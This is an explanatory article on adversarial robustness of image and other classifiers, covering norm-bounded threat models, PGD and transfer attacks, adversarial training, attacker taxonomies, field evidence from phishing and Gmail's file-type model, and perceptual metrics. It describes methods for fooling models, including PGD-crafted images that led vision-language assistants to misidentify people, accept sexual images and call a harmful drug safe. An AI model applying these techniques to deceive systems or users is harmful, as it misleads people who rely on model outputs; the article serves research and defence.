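# Adversarial robustness beyond norm bounds: attacks on cameras, video matching, spam filters and speech systems

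## What does the norm-bounded threat model assume?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to give correct answers when someone has designed its input to make it fail. Engineers met the problem early in spam filtering, where senders rewrote their messages to get past the filter. It became a large research field after 2013, when computer-vision researchers showed that a change too faint for a person to see could make an image-recognition network name the wrong object. Most work since then has assumed that an attacker receives an ordinary image and may alter it only by a small, measured amount. Many attackers face no such limit. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the picture, and a spammer can write an entirely new message. The field's vocabulary, standard methods and most of its published results still come from the limited problem, so whether those results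 apply to less restricted attackers depends on the assumptions behind the limit.

### Classifiers and their errors

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "stop sign". For an image classifier, the input x is a row of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel, or three if the image is in colour, usually from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). A neural network computes a score for every label, and the softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which users can read as probabilities. The model returns the label with the largest number.

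Training uses a loss, L(x, y), to measure how far the model's output for x is from the correct label y. The common cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. If the model assigns the correct label a probability of 90%, the loss is about 0.1, and if it assigns 1%, the loss is about 4.6. Training software computes the gradient of the loss, which is how steeply the loss rises or falls with a tiny change in each of the network's internal parameters, and then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss.

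An attacker can use the same method to change the input while keeping the parameters fixed. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a photograph that would make a network give it a chosen label. They got AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich", with changes that averaged about 0.0065 on the brightness scale. They named such inputs adversarial examples. Size alone did not explain the errors. On handwritten digits, a network was still right about half the time when random noise made the digits hardly readable, but it was never right after much weaker changes found by the search.

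The term "adversarial example" has since broadened. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses it for any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, whether or not it is a modified version of a benign input. This includes spam messages written from scratch.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small changes can have an effect. The model multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker raises every input with a positive weight by a small amount ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by the same amount, the total rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The change in the total therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more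 than ε. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so with an average weight magnitude of 0.1 and an ε of 0.03, the total shifts by about 9, which may be enough to change the label. Random noise has less effect because its contributions to the total mostly cancel out. The paper argues that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply to them.

### How large is a change?

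Write δ for the list of differences between the altered input and the original. A norm condenses that list into a single size. The l_p norms all follow one recipe: raise the absolute value of each difference to the power p, add up the results, and take the p-th root. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three versions in common use:

- l_0 counts how many pixels have changed, however much each one changed. As *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (2020) points out, it is not a true norm: doubling a change should double its norm, and here the count stays where it was.
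- l_2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences.
- l_infinity is the largest change to any single value. A limit on it lets the attacker alter every pixel at once, so long as none moves further than the limit.

The six-pixel row [0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1], a pattern of thin black and white stripes, illustrates how these measures behave.

| Alteration | New row | l_0 | l_2 | l_infinity |
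|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the stripes by one place | [1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0] | 6 | √6 ≈ 2.45 | 1 |
| Change every pixel by 0.03 | [0.03, 0.97, 0.03, 0.97, 0.03, 0.97] | 6 | 0.03 × √6 ≈ 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Replace the stripes with flat grey | [0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5] | 6 | √1.5 ≈ 1.22 | 0.5 |

A viewer sees the same stripes in the shifted row, but by every measure in the table the shift is as large as any change to this row can be, because each pixel has gone from one end of the scale to the other. Adding 0.03 to each black pixel and subtracting it from each white one, since white is already at the top of the scale, gives tiny l_2 and l_infinity distances. The flat grey in the third row removes the pattern entirely, yet it is closer to the original than the shifted stripes are in both l_2 and l_infinity.

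Stripes one pixel wide are an extreme case, and a patch of clear sky would hardly change if shifted. But Gilmer and colleagues note that moving a photograph by one pixel is subtle to a person and, for most images, large in any l_p norm. How well any distance can track human perception is a separate research problem. Carlini and Wagner, who helped make these three measures standard, wrote that none of them matches human judgement perfectly.

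Even a single norm can assign the same size to very different changes. The l_1 norm, the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.6 whether one pixel changes by 0.6 or six pixels change by 0.1 each. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) reports successful attacks of equal l_1 size that differ in their largest single change and in how widely they spread over the image.

### The standard problem and the standard attack

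With a norm and a limit ε in hand, the attacker's task becomes a compact piece of mathematics. Given an input x with correct label y:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The attacker looks for the change, no larger than ε, that makes the model most wrong. The allowed inputs form a region around x called the norm ball. A typical limit for images is 8/255 in l_infinity, or about 0.03. Ordinary image files store brightness in steps of 1/255, so the attacker may change each value by at most eight steps. Gilmer and colleagues found essentially the same rules in well over fifty papers on defences.

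Nobody can solve the problem exactly for a large network in reasonable time, so attackers approximate. The fast gradient sign method, introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, needs the least computation. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then moves every pixel once, by the full ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. It starts at a random position inside the norm ball, computes the gradient there, and moves each pixel slightly up or down according to the gradient's sign. If this takes the input outside the ball, PGD moves it back to the nearest allowed position, which under l_infinity only means cutting any pixel change larger than ε back to ε. It then computes a new gradient and repeats. Attackers usually run PGD from several random positions and keep the result with the highest loss.

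In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much PGD's random starting point matters by running it from 100,000 such points for individual test images. The runs ended in many different places but at very similar loss values, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The evidence is good for the networks they tried, but this remains a conjecture. A defence can also distort the gradients so that PGD gets stuck even though damaging inputs exist nearby. For this reason, Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep-learning theory, that one failed attack is no evidence of robustness. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues cited 18 proposed defences that later attacks had shown to be weaker than first reported. A model's accuracy under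 attack is therefore an upper bound on its robustness, and a better attack may lower that bound.

### Training on attacked inputs

In adversarial training, the software runs an attack such as PGD against the current network on each batch of training images, then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images, with their original labels. Formally, the goal is to find the parameters θ that minimise the average, over the data, of the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in the norm ball. This is ordinary training with the loss on each example replaced by the maximum that the attacker tries to reach.

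The early gains were large. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier against their one-step attack and cut its error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD and reported more than 89% accuracy on the same kind of digits under their strongest attacks, but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

*RobustBench* (2020) introduced the public leaderboard on which researchers now compare such models. It runs the same four attacks on every entry. In *VanillaBench* (2026), Bunzel reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model listed there gets 93.6% of untouched images right and 75.28% under attack at 8/255. Nine years after Mądry and colleagues, an attacker who may change each value by up to eight brightness steps can still leave the best model wrong on about a quarter of the test set, including the 6% or so that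 it gets wrong without an attack. Robust models are also less accurate on untouched images than the best ordinary classifier, which gets 99.5% right on CIFAR-10. Bunzel compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with the best ordinary model for each task, and found average accuracy losses of 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points. Part of that gap comes from weaker network designs; against ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the average loss was 3.5 to 17.5 points. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) describes progress on the leaderboard as having plateaued.

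### What the attacker knows

PGD uses gradients, which are computed from the model's parameters. An attacker who knows the parameters and everything else about the system has white-box access. A black-box attacker has no access to the internals, though many can send inputs and observe the outputs. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend that defenders plan for the white-box case. They base this on Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when attackers know how it works, because designs leak. The defender may keep a small secret, such as fresh random numbers, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system.

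Black-box attackers can build adversarial examples on a different model from the one they are attacking, because an example that fools one model often fools another. This is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues had already observed it between networks with different designs and between networks trained on separate halves of a dataset. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) used transfer in an attack in *Transferability in Machine Learning*. They sent 800 queries to a classifier hosted by Amazon, trained a simple substitute model on the answers, and built adversarial examples on the substitute. The Amazon classifier misclassified 96% of them, and a Google-hosted classifier misclassified 89%. The success rate depends on the models involved. In the same paper, examples built on several kinds of model fooled a decision tree between 47% and 89% of the time and a neural network between 1%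 and 38% of the time.

### Three assumptions in the standard rules

The formula's first unstated assumption is that x is given. The attacker starts from an image drawn at random from the data and cannot choose it. A robustness score is an average over many such draws. The threat model therefore doesn't cover an attacker who can pick a favourable original, or one who has no original at all.

The second assumption is that the change must be small, and that a small enough change never alters what the picture shows. The altered image therefore keeps the label y of the nearby original. This is hard to dispute for limits like 8/255 on photographs, but it becomes less reliable as ε grows. As the flat grey row shows, a limit large enough to allow a shift of fine stripes also allows images with no stripes at all.

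The third assumption is that the attacker can change the model's input directly. Carlini and colleagues call this assumption common and often implicit. The formula adds δ to the numbers the classifier receives, so the attacker can raise one pixel by 0.03 and lower its neighbour by the same amount. Someone attacking a camera from the street lacks this control because the lens, sensor and image processing come between the scene and those numbers. Malware authors have a related problem because, although they control the whole file, they may have to guess which features of it the detector uses.

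The standard rules usually also require the defender to move first by committing to a model, which the attacker then studies before responding. Gilmer and colleagues note that this order matters a lot, because a defender who moves second can collect samples of the attack and train on them.

### Five constraints on an attacker

Gilmer and colleagues replaced the single rule about perturbation size with five cases. The cases differ in whether someone else supplies the attacker's starting point and in what must remain true of the input the attacker finally submits.

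The tightest constraint is the indistinguishable perturbation, where the attacker receives a starting input and may change it only in ways that a person could not detect. Carlini and Wagner made the Inception v3 network mislabel photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a difference that no viewer can see. Whether attackers outside a laboratory need to make their changes undetectable is disputed.

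Under a content-preserving constraint, the attacker still starts from a given input but may change it in any way that preserves its content. For example, someone pirating a boxing match must show that fight well enough for viewers to enjoy it, while evading software that compares the stream with the official broadcast. The pirate can crop the video or add a thick border. Viewers will notice these changes but won't mind, because they also want the pirate to succeed.

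An attacker who only needs a non-suspicious input does not have to start from a particular original and may submit anything that a human observer would accept as ordinary. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a group of people banned from a building, where cameras match faces against a list and guards watch the door. Any member may try to enter in any disguise, as long as they look to the guards like a real person with an uncovered face.

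Under a content constraint, the attacker can submit any input that carries a required payload. A spam message, for example, must deliver an advertisement but can use whatever words or pictures will get it past the filter. Content preservation is stricter, since it might require a picture of one particular cat where a content constraint would allow a picture of any cat. Malware is also content-constrained, with a working program as the payload and no human viewer involved.

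The last type of attacker is unconstrained and may submit any input. For example, a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can hold up a mask, a photograph or something that doesn't look like a face, because nobody else is looking.

The constraints on someone attacking the same piece of equipment can change from day to day. Without the guards, for example, the people with the disguises become unconstrained attackers. The categories also don't cover what an attacker can physically make or how much the attacker knows about the model. Any threat model must address these two questions separately, because it describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do.

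The norm-bounded attack fits none of the five exactly. It is closest to the indistinguishable perturbation, because a small enough norm guarantees that nobody can see the change. But many changes that a person would miss lie far outside the norm bound, as the shifted stripes show.

### Why researchers chose a norm

Despite this loose fit, researchers use a norm mainly because it makes attacks easy to score. Scoring an attack requires the correct label of the altered input, and people can't label the millions of altered images needed for training and testing. A norm ball provides these labels without human labelling, since every image inside it inherits the label of the image at its centre. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that image classification needs some such tie to the original, because if an attacker swaps a cat for a dog, the classifier's answer should change.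 The community settled on a norm as a stand-in for visual similarity.

Goodfellow and colleagues also argued from the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should not react to smaller differences. This argument is sound for the smallest limits, but not for 8/255, which is eight times coarser and where the justification depends on what people can see.

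Norm bounds were also convenient. PGD can enforce an l_infinity limit by clipping values, and mathematicians can prove theorems about a precise set of allowed changes. Precision also makes claims testable. Carlini and colleagues observe that without a stated threat model a defence is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, whereas a single counterexample can refute the claim that "this model withstands any l_2 change up to 1.5". According to the 2018 paper on the rules of the game, which Goodfellow co-wrote, he, Shlens and Szegedy had meant the norm-bounded task as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and they hoped that a solution would generalise to harder problems.

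Researchers still use the norm-bounded toy problem. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026), which concerns models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions, adopts PGD under an l_infinity limit as "the field-standard threat model". Rando and colleagues describe the toy problem as still largely unsolved.

In defending the norm-bounded threat model, *RobustBench*, Rando and colleagues, and Carlini and colleagues all treat resistance to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. It is not sufficient because a model can withstand every change inside the norm ball and still fail on a cropped picture outside it. It is necessary whenever a realistic attacker can make every change in the ball and others too, as someone who uploads an image file generally can. The case for necessity is weaker when the attacker works through a camera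 or a loudspeaker and cannot set the model's input value by value. Such an attacker may be unable to produce the one faint pattern that defeats the model, but able to produce a large, obvious change that the norm-bounded test does not cover.

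## Do real attackers need small perturbations?

The norm-bounded problem matters directly for security if some attackers must keep their changes small. Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that nobody had identified such an attacker. Their argument has four premises:

1. Research that claims to improve security should protect a real kind of system against an attacker who could plausibly exist.
2. Such an attacker takes the easiest route to the goal, including routes that involve no machine learning.
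3. An attacker has to make undetectable changes only if a visible change would defeat the purpose.
4. No known product, service or system puts its attackers in that position.

They concluded that defences against small perturbations lacked a strong security motivation, and that researchers should either study less restricted attackers or present these defences as a contribution to machine learning in general.

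The fourth premise rests on a search by Gilmer and colleagues, who looked for a real system whose attackers needed indistinguishable changes and found no compelling case. They accepted that subtlety often helps, since an attacker who goes unnoticed can deny the attack or keep using it for longer. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can usually try a visible one or start from a different input. They called their examples sketches, not full analyses, and a single realistic case would refute the premise.

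### Subtle attacks and their cheaper rivals

Papers on defences often describe an attacker who alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car ignores it. Researchers had fooled sign classifiers with stickers, which took effort and expertise and were easy to see. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a vandal could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. This works in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of the car's software. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car must cope with missing signs anyway. Someone who only wants to cause a crash therefore has little reason to alter a sign subtly, though it would take road tests to show whether altered signs affect cars on sale.

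A motorist avoiding speed-camera fines has a better reason to be subtle, because a police officer may look at the licence plate. But if the software misreads the plate, the photograph will probably go to a human reviewer, who can read it correctly. A spray that overexposes the photograph, a retractable cover or fake mud would stop the reviewer from reading it too.

Face recognition at a guarded door raises the same difficulty. Researchers designed patterned glasses that made a recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. A guard could still compare the wearer with the photograph on the system's screen, so an impostor would do better with a prosthetic disguise that fools both the guard and the system.

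In both cases, a person can still see the correct answer after an invisible change. The change helps the attacker only if that person either never checks or trusts the machine's answer over what they see.

Malware has no human viewer. Two of the defence papers that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed assumed that the attacker starts with a randomly chosen malicious program and changes only a few of the features that the detector measures. Real malware authors have no reason to limit themselves this way, and some already write polymorphic viruses, which encrypt their harmful code and vary the decryption routine from copy to copy.

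### The test set attack

Some attackers don't need to alter anything. They can submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. If the model errs on a fraction e of such inputs, and each attempt is an independent draw, the attacker needs 1/e attempts on average. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

Defences that lower ordinary accuracy raise e. Bunzel reported CIFAR-10 error rates of 0.5% for the best ordinary model and 6.4% for the most robust one. At those rates, an attacker would need an average of about 200 attempts against the ordinary model but only about 16 against the robust one. The chance of success within 20 attempts would be about 10% against the ordinary model and 73% against the robust one.

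People do attack models this way, at least for fun. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that detects hot dogs in photographs, posted its mistakes on Twitter. They fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, presumably without any training in machine learning.

The attack suits someone who can choose among many inputs, will accept any error and can fail without serious consequences. A social media site that bans users after their first forbidden upload makes it much harder. The attack does not show that a robust model is worse against every attacker. Accuracy under norm-bounded attack already counts mistakes on unperturbed inputs, and an attacker who can compute perturbations will still find the ordinary model far easier to fool. The robust model's loss of ordinary accuracy matters most when attackers cannot compute perturbations or choose not to.

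### Goodfellow's dissent

Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, disagreed with the others about which errors matter, and Gilmer and colleagues printed his view under its own heading. The others held that a classifier that errs over a larger volume of possible inputs should, intuitively, be easier to attack. Goodfellow thought that this volume was usually irrelevant. In his view, what matters in ordinary use is how often errors occur, and security also depends on whether attackers can find the errors easily, repeat them reliably and use them against other models.

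His example was the fast gradient sign method, which produces one altered image for each original. Together these images occupy zero volume in the space of possible inputs, so someone guessing at random would practically never hit one. Yet the method finds an error with very high probability against most undefended models.

This is a good objection to using volume as a measure of security. It is a weaker defence of the stop-sign scenario, because knocking over a sign is also easy, repeatable and effective against every model. Goodfellow also defended small-norm research on grounds that do not require a realistic attacker. In a footnote, he described work that reveals fundamental shortcomings of neural networks, or advances in them, as useful basic research that might later have implications for security.

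### When is a robust model worth its cost?

Goodfellow considered it too optimistic to assume that attackers never appear and too pessimistic to assume that they always do. Suppose that a fraction p of inputs comes from attackers who use the norm-bounded attack. A model with ordinary accuracy A and accuracy R under attack then has an expected accuracy of

(1 − p) × A + p × R.

A robust model gives up some A to gain some R. The two models break even when

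p = loss in A / (loss in A + gain in R).

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a plot of this trade-off from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018). Adversarial logit pairing is a form of adversarial training with an added penalty that grows with the difference between the network's scores for an image and for its attacked version. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it raised accuracy under attack from 0.7% for ordinary training to 27.9%, but accuracy on untouched images fell to 72%. According to the plot, the defended model is the better choice only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time.

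The gain under attack is 27.2 percentage points, so a break-even point of 7.1% implies a loss of about 2.1 points on untouched images, since 2.1 / (2.1 + 27.2) ≈ 0.07. Ordinary adversarial training reached only 3.9% under attack and was not the best choice at any value of p.

The 7.1% break-even point depends heavily on the strength of the attack. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released models under the same norm limit but ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps, where Kannan and colleagues had used at most ten. Accuracy under attack fell to 0.6%. If the loss on untouched images was still 2.1 points, and the ordinary model got nothing right under the longer attack, attackers would have to supply about 78% of all inputs before the defence improved overall accuracy. Kannan and colleagues told Engstrom and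 colleagues that the original results came from different, unreleased models, so the test does not directly refute them.

Later defences offer a real trade between accuracy on untouched images and accuracy under attack. In Bunzel's CIFAR-10 figures, the robust model loses 5.9 percentage points on untouched images and gains 75.3 on attacked ones, assuming the ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong. The two models are equally accurate overall when 7.3% of images are attacked, which is close to the 2018 figure by coincidence.

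The formula also weights all errors equally. If missing an attack is ten times as bad as an ordinary mistake, the gain in R counts ten times as much and the 7.1% threshold falls to about 0.8%. A bank might therefore accept a robust model even when attacks are rare. But p counts only people who use the norm-bounded attack. Thieves and spammers who succeed with cruder methods do not raise p, however many there are, so the result depends on which attacks people actually use.

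### How attackers behave

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics against machine learning systems. The team, which included researchers from Meta and the security company Norton, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They found no real incident caused by adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

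Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, a neural network that looks for websites imitating real brands to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages, which then went to human experts. The researchers found that the vast majority were out-of-distribution inputs, unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found simple tricks that phishers had known for decades.

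A 2021 contest gave some indication of how much effort an attack takes. Entrants had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they could not see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Research papers usually measure an attacker's effort in queries, but a criminal may care more about the hours spent. Of the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human labour.

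Many attackers also get little feedback. Facebook's spam detector has several layers, and the upper ones block bulk activity such as repeated queries before most of it reaches the deep-learning models. The system delays its response, so spammers may not know which message was detected or whether machine learning was involved.

This evidence doesn't rule out gradient attacks. The 9,000 pages were those that the detector classified with low confidence. A successful attack might have made it confidently wrong, and the page would then never have reached the experts. Victims may not recognise such an attack either. Apruzzese and colleagues write that perhaps real attackers do compute gradients, but "we cannot prove it (yet)".

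*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) partly fills this gap with a larger field study. It ran detectors on about 451,000 real phishing pages and reviewed by hand 6,000 of the pages they missed, 1,000 for each of six detectors, four of which relied on logos. Depending on the detector, between 35% and 76% of the missed pages had visible differences from the genuine brand. Phishers had removed logos, changed their colours or, in one case, written "facebook" in capitals. Outdated logos accounted for up to 19% of a detector's failures, though a phisher might use an old logo without meaning to evade detection.

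The other missed pages had logos that looked right to the reviewers. Ji and colleagues suggest that some may be deliberate adversarial examples, partly because many of the logos' similarity scores fell just short of the detector's threshold. This is weak evidence of intent, because any missed logo has to score below the threshold, and for one detector "just below" meant scores from 0.6 to 0.83. All 206 lookalike logos examined for that detector also scored under 0.7 on a standard measure of structural similarity, on which identical images score 1, so they were probably not faint alterations of the reference logos. However, the researchers did not know which originals the phishers had copied.

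Other reviews agree but add little field data. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) notes that academics carried out some of the best-known "real-world" attacks, without malice and with no obvious criminal use. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends the argument to systems that detect network intruders. Outsiders normally cannot see such a model's gradients or query it, so simple changes made blindly are more practical. The paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues for its claim that no intruder is known to have used gradients.

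### Where gradients or subtlety pay

A gradient attack can be the easier route, as a case involving Gmail shows. Gmail used a neural network called Magika to identify the type of each attached file and send it to the right malware scanner. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) used gradients to choose which bytes of a file to change, editing only parts that did not affect how the file worked, such as comments. Changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify the file 90% of the time. With Gmail's permission, they then sent a malicious PDF through the service to their own account. To do this, they also removed the file extension and evaded an older file-type checker.

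Disguising malware from a specialist scanner is usually laborious, but an attacker could send it to the wrong scanner by changing a few bytes. Google had also published the exact network that Gmail was using. Premise 2 therefore doesn't always favour the crude attack.

The attackers still had no need to keep the change small. Nasr and colleagues counted altered bytes to measure difficulty and compare defences, but they say that a file with 1,000 altered bytes is just as malicious if it still works. This was a problem for adversarial training, because attackers who changed more bytes than the training had allowed for succeeded almost every time. The training also lowered accuracy on ordinary files, from 99% to 97% when it covered changes of 10 bytes and to below 90% when it covered 15. The team dropped the method, and Google deployed a different defence that scrambles the network's input with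 a secret key.

The most direct challenge to premise 4 comes from AI models that answer questions about pictures. People now ask these models whether a news photograph is genuine or a medicine is safe. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) argues that attacks on such models are harmful because they are imperceptible. If the picture looks normal, the user has no sign that the model is responding to something else. Unlike in the licence plate and guarded door examples, a person here sees the same image as the model but acts on the model's description of it.

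Zhang and colleagues used an old attack, ordinary PGD, against several public CLIP models, which match images to captions, and relied on the resulting images also fooling commercial systems such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make models misidentify people or accept sexual images, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. In another demonstration, a model approved a drug as safe during pregnancy even though it can cause birth defects.

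These demonstrations supply the kind of realistic scenario that Gilmer and colleagues could not find in 2018, at least for subtle changes. They are the work of researchers, so they are not evidence that criminals have changed their habits. It is also less clear whether the changes must be indistinguishable. The attacker chooses the picture and the user normally never sees the original, so visible grain or blur might pass as long as the result looks like an ordinary photograph. Such a picture is closer to a non-suspicious input than to an indistinguishable perturbation. Changes would have to be indistinguishable where viewers already know the original, such as a widely published news photograph.

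## How can anyone tell whether an altered input keeps its content?

An altered image keeps the original's label if the change stays within a small norm ball. If an attacker can recolour a photograph, warp it or redraw parts of it, the label may no longer fit, so a person or a program has to judge whether it does.

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* shows four altered versions of a photograph of a rose hip, all with the same largest pixel change (l_infinity distance) of 240/255. Noise, motion blur and stronger colours leave the fruit recognisable, but the fourth change turns the picture into one of a different class. Any l_infinity limit wide enough to allow the harmless changes also allows the fourth. A model that labelled every image within that limit "rose hip" would get a perfect robustness score but be wrong about the fourth picture.

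### Unnoticed, ordinary or still the same content

Depending on the attacker's constraints, the judge may need to check that viewers notice no change, that they find the input ordinary or that they still get the content. Research on unrestricted attacks often treats these requirements as one. A single colour photograph of a bedroom is enough to separate them:

| Alteration | Unnoticed beside the original? | Ordinary on its own? | Still shows a bedroom? |
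|---|---|---|---|
| Change the lowest-order bit of each pixel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Convert to black and white | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cover with heavy coloured speckle | No | No | Yes |
| Replace the bed with a desk, leaving no trace | No | Yes | No |

If viewers can't see a change even with the original beside the altered image, the content is the same to them. A visible change can also preserve the content. Viewers who never see the original can notice only that something looks odd. That doesn't show whether the content changed, since an image can look ordinary after its content has changed or look odd with its content intact.

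"Content" also needs a definition. If an edit replaces the bed in a photo of a bedroom, the photo still shows a bedroom, but it no longer accurately shows a room advertised for rent. The definition also depends on the audience, since people watching a pirated film will put up with cropping that a film archive would reject.

In *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) made attacks that fall between these categories. They used StyleGAN, a network that generates realistic pictures from two sets of internal variables. They adjusted the variables in small steps, following the gradient of the target classifier's loss, until the classifier made a mistake. Changing the "noise" variables altered fine detail in ways viewers could barely see. Changing the "style" variables altered colours and poses, and sometimes added or removed objects.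 The paper describes the results as almost indistinguishable from natural images, meaning that they look ordinary, but anyone comparing one with its original would notice a missing piece of furniture.

### Learned perceptual distance

A program can judge similarity if it has a distance that matches human perception better than a norm does. The usual choice is Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which comes from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. LPIPS passes both images through a network already trained to recognise objects, such as AlexNet. Each layer l of the network produces a grid of Nₗ positions, with a list of numbers, called features, at every position i. LPIPS scales each list to length 1 and then computes

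d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σᵢ ‖wₗ ⊙ (yₗᵢ − y⁰ₗᵢ)‖₂²

Here y and y⁰ are the scaled features of the two images, and ⊙ multiplies each feature difference by its weight from the list wₗ. The formula squares the weighted differences and adds them at each position, then averages over positions and sums over layers. Suppose a layer had one position and two features, with values (3, 4) for one image and (4, 3) for the other. Scaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so with both weights at 1 the layer contributes 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

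The weights come from human judgements. People saw a 64-by-64-pixel patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. Across six test sets, l_2 distance agreed with people's choices 63.2% of the time, and AlexNet's features agreed 68.9% of the time even without learned weights. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time.

Zhang, Isola and colleagues chose small patches so that the meaning of a scene would have less influence on the answers. LPIPS therefore measures low-level resemblance, not whether a label still applies. Repainting "30" as "80" on a speed-limit sign in a street scene would probably give a small distance, while a second photograph of the same sign from across the road would give a large one.

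A robustness test with an LPIPS limit is also circular, because it uses one neural network to define which errors of another network count. *R-LPIPS* (2023) points out that distances built on deep features inherit the features' sensitivity to adversarial changes. Ghildyal and Liu measured this sensitivity in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023), using 12,227 sets of patches where all the human judges had preferred the same distorted version. They ran PGD on the version that the metric rated closer to the original, to try to make it rate the other version closer. The attack changed no pixel value by more than about four brightness steps out of 255.

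PGD reversed 78% of the judgements on which the AlexNet version of LPIPS had agreed with people, and 88% for a version built on the VGG network. It reversed only 24% for plain l_2 distance, although l_2 had agreed with people less often before the attack (80% of the time, against 92% for LPIPS with AlexNet). Images made to fool the AlexNet version, by slightly warping them and then applying PGD, also reversed between 10% and 43% of the correct judgements of 18 other metrics.

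These attacks made LPIPS overstate a difference that people could hardly see. In a robustness test, that error would put a barely visible change outside the limit, so the test would miss it. If LPIPS instead understated a difference, the test could include pictures whose content had changed and penalise a model for correctly changing its answer. Ghildyal and Liu did not test for that error. *R-LPIPS* proposes a hardened version of the metric, but hardening requires someone to decide in advance which changes are too small to matter, which is the decision the metric was supposed to be used for. Defences that train on attacks within an LPIPS limit have the same problem.

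### How a competition scored unrestricted attacks

A 2021 contest used both learned distance and human judges. About a hundred teams altered ImageNet photographs to fool classifiers that they could not inspect, as described by Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*. In the first two stages, a program calculated

score = 100 × S × √(1 − F/200) × √(1 − 2(D − 0.2)).

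S is the share of images that fooled the classifier. F is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), capped at 200, which compares the statistics of the whole set of altered images with those of the originals. D is the LPIPS distance, with values below 0.2 counted as 0.2 and values above 0.7 counted as 0.7. An entry with an 80% success rate, an FID of 50 and an LPIPS distance of 0.45 would score about 49.

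For the final, the organisers ran the teams' programs on 5,000 new photographs and showed five people each successful attack beside its original. If the majority thought the meaning had changed, the image scored zero. Otherwise it scored up to one point, depending on its average rating for visual quality. The winning team scored 2,210 out of a possible 5,000.

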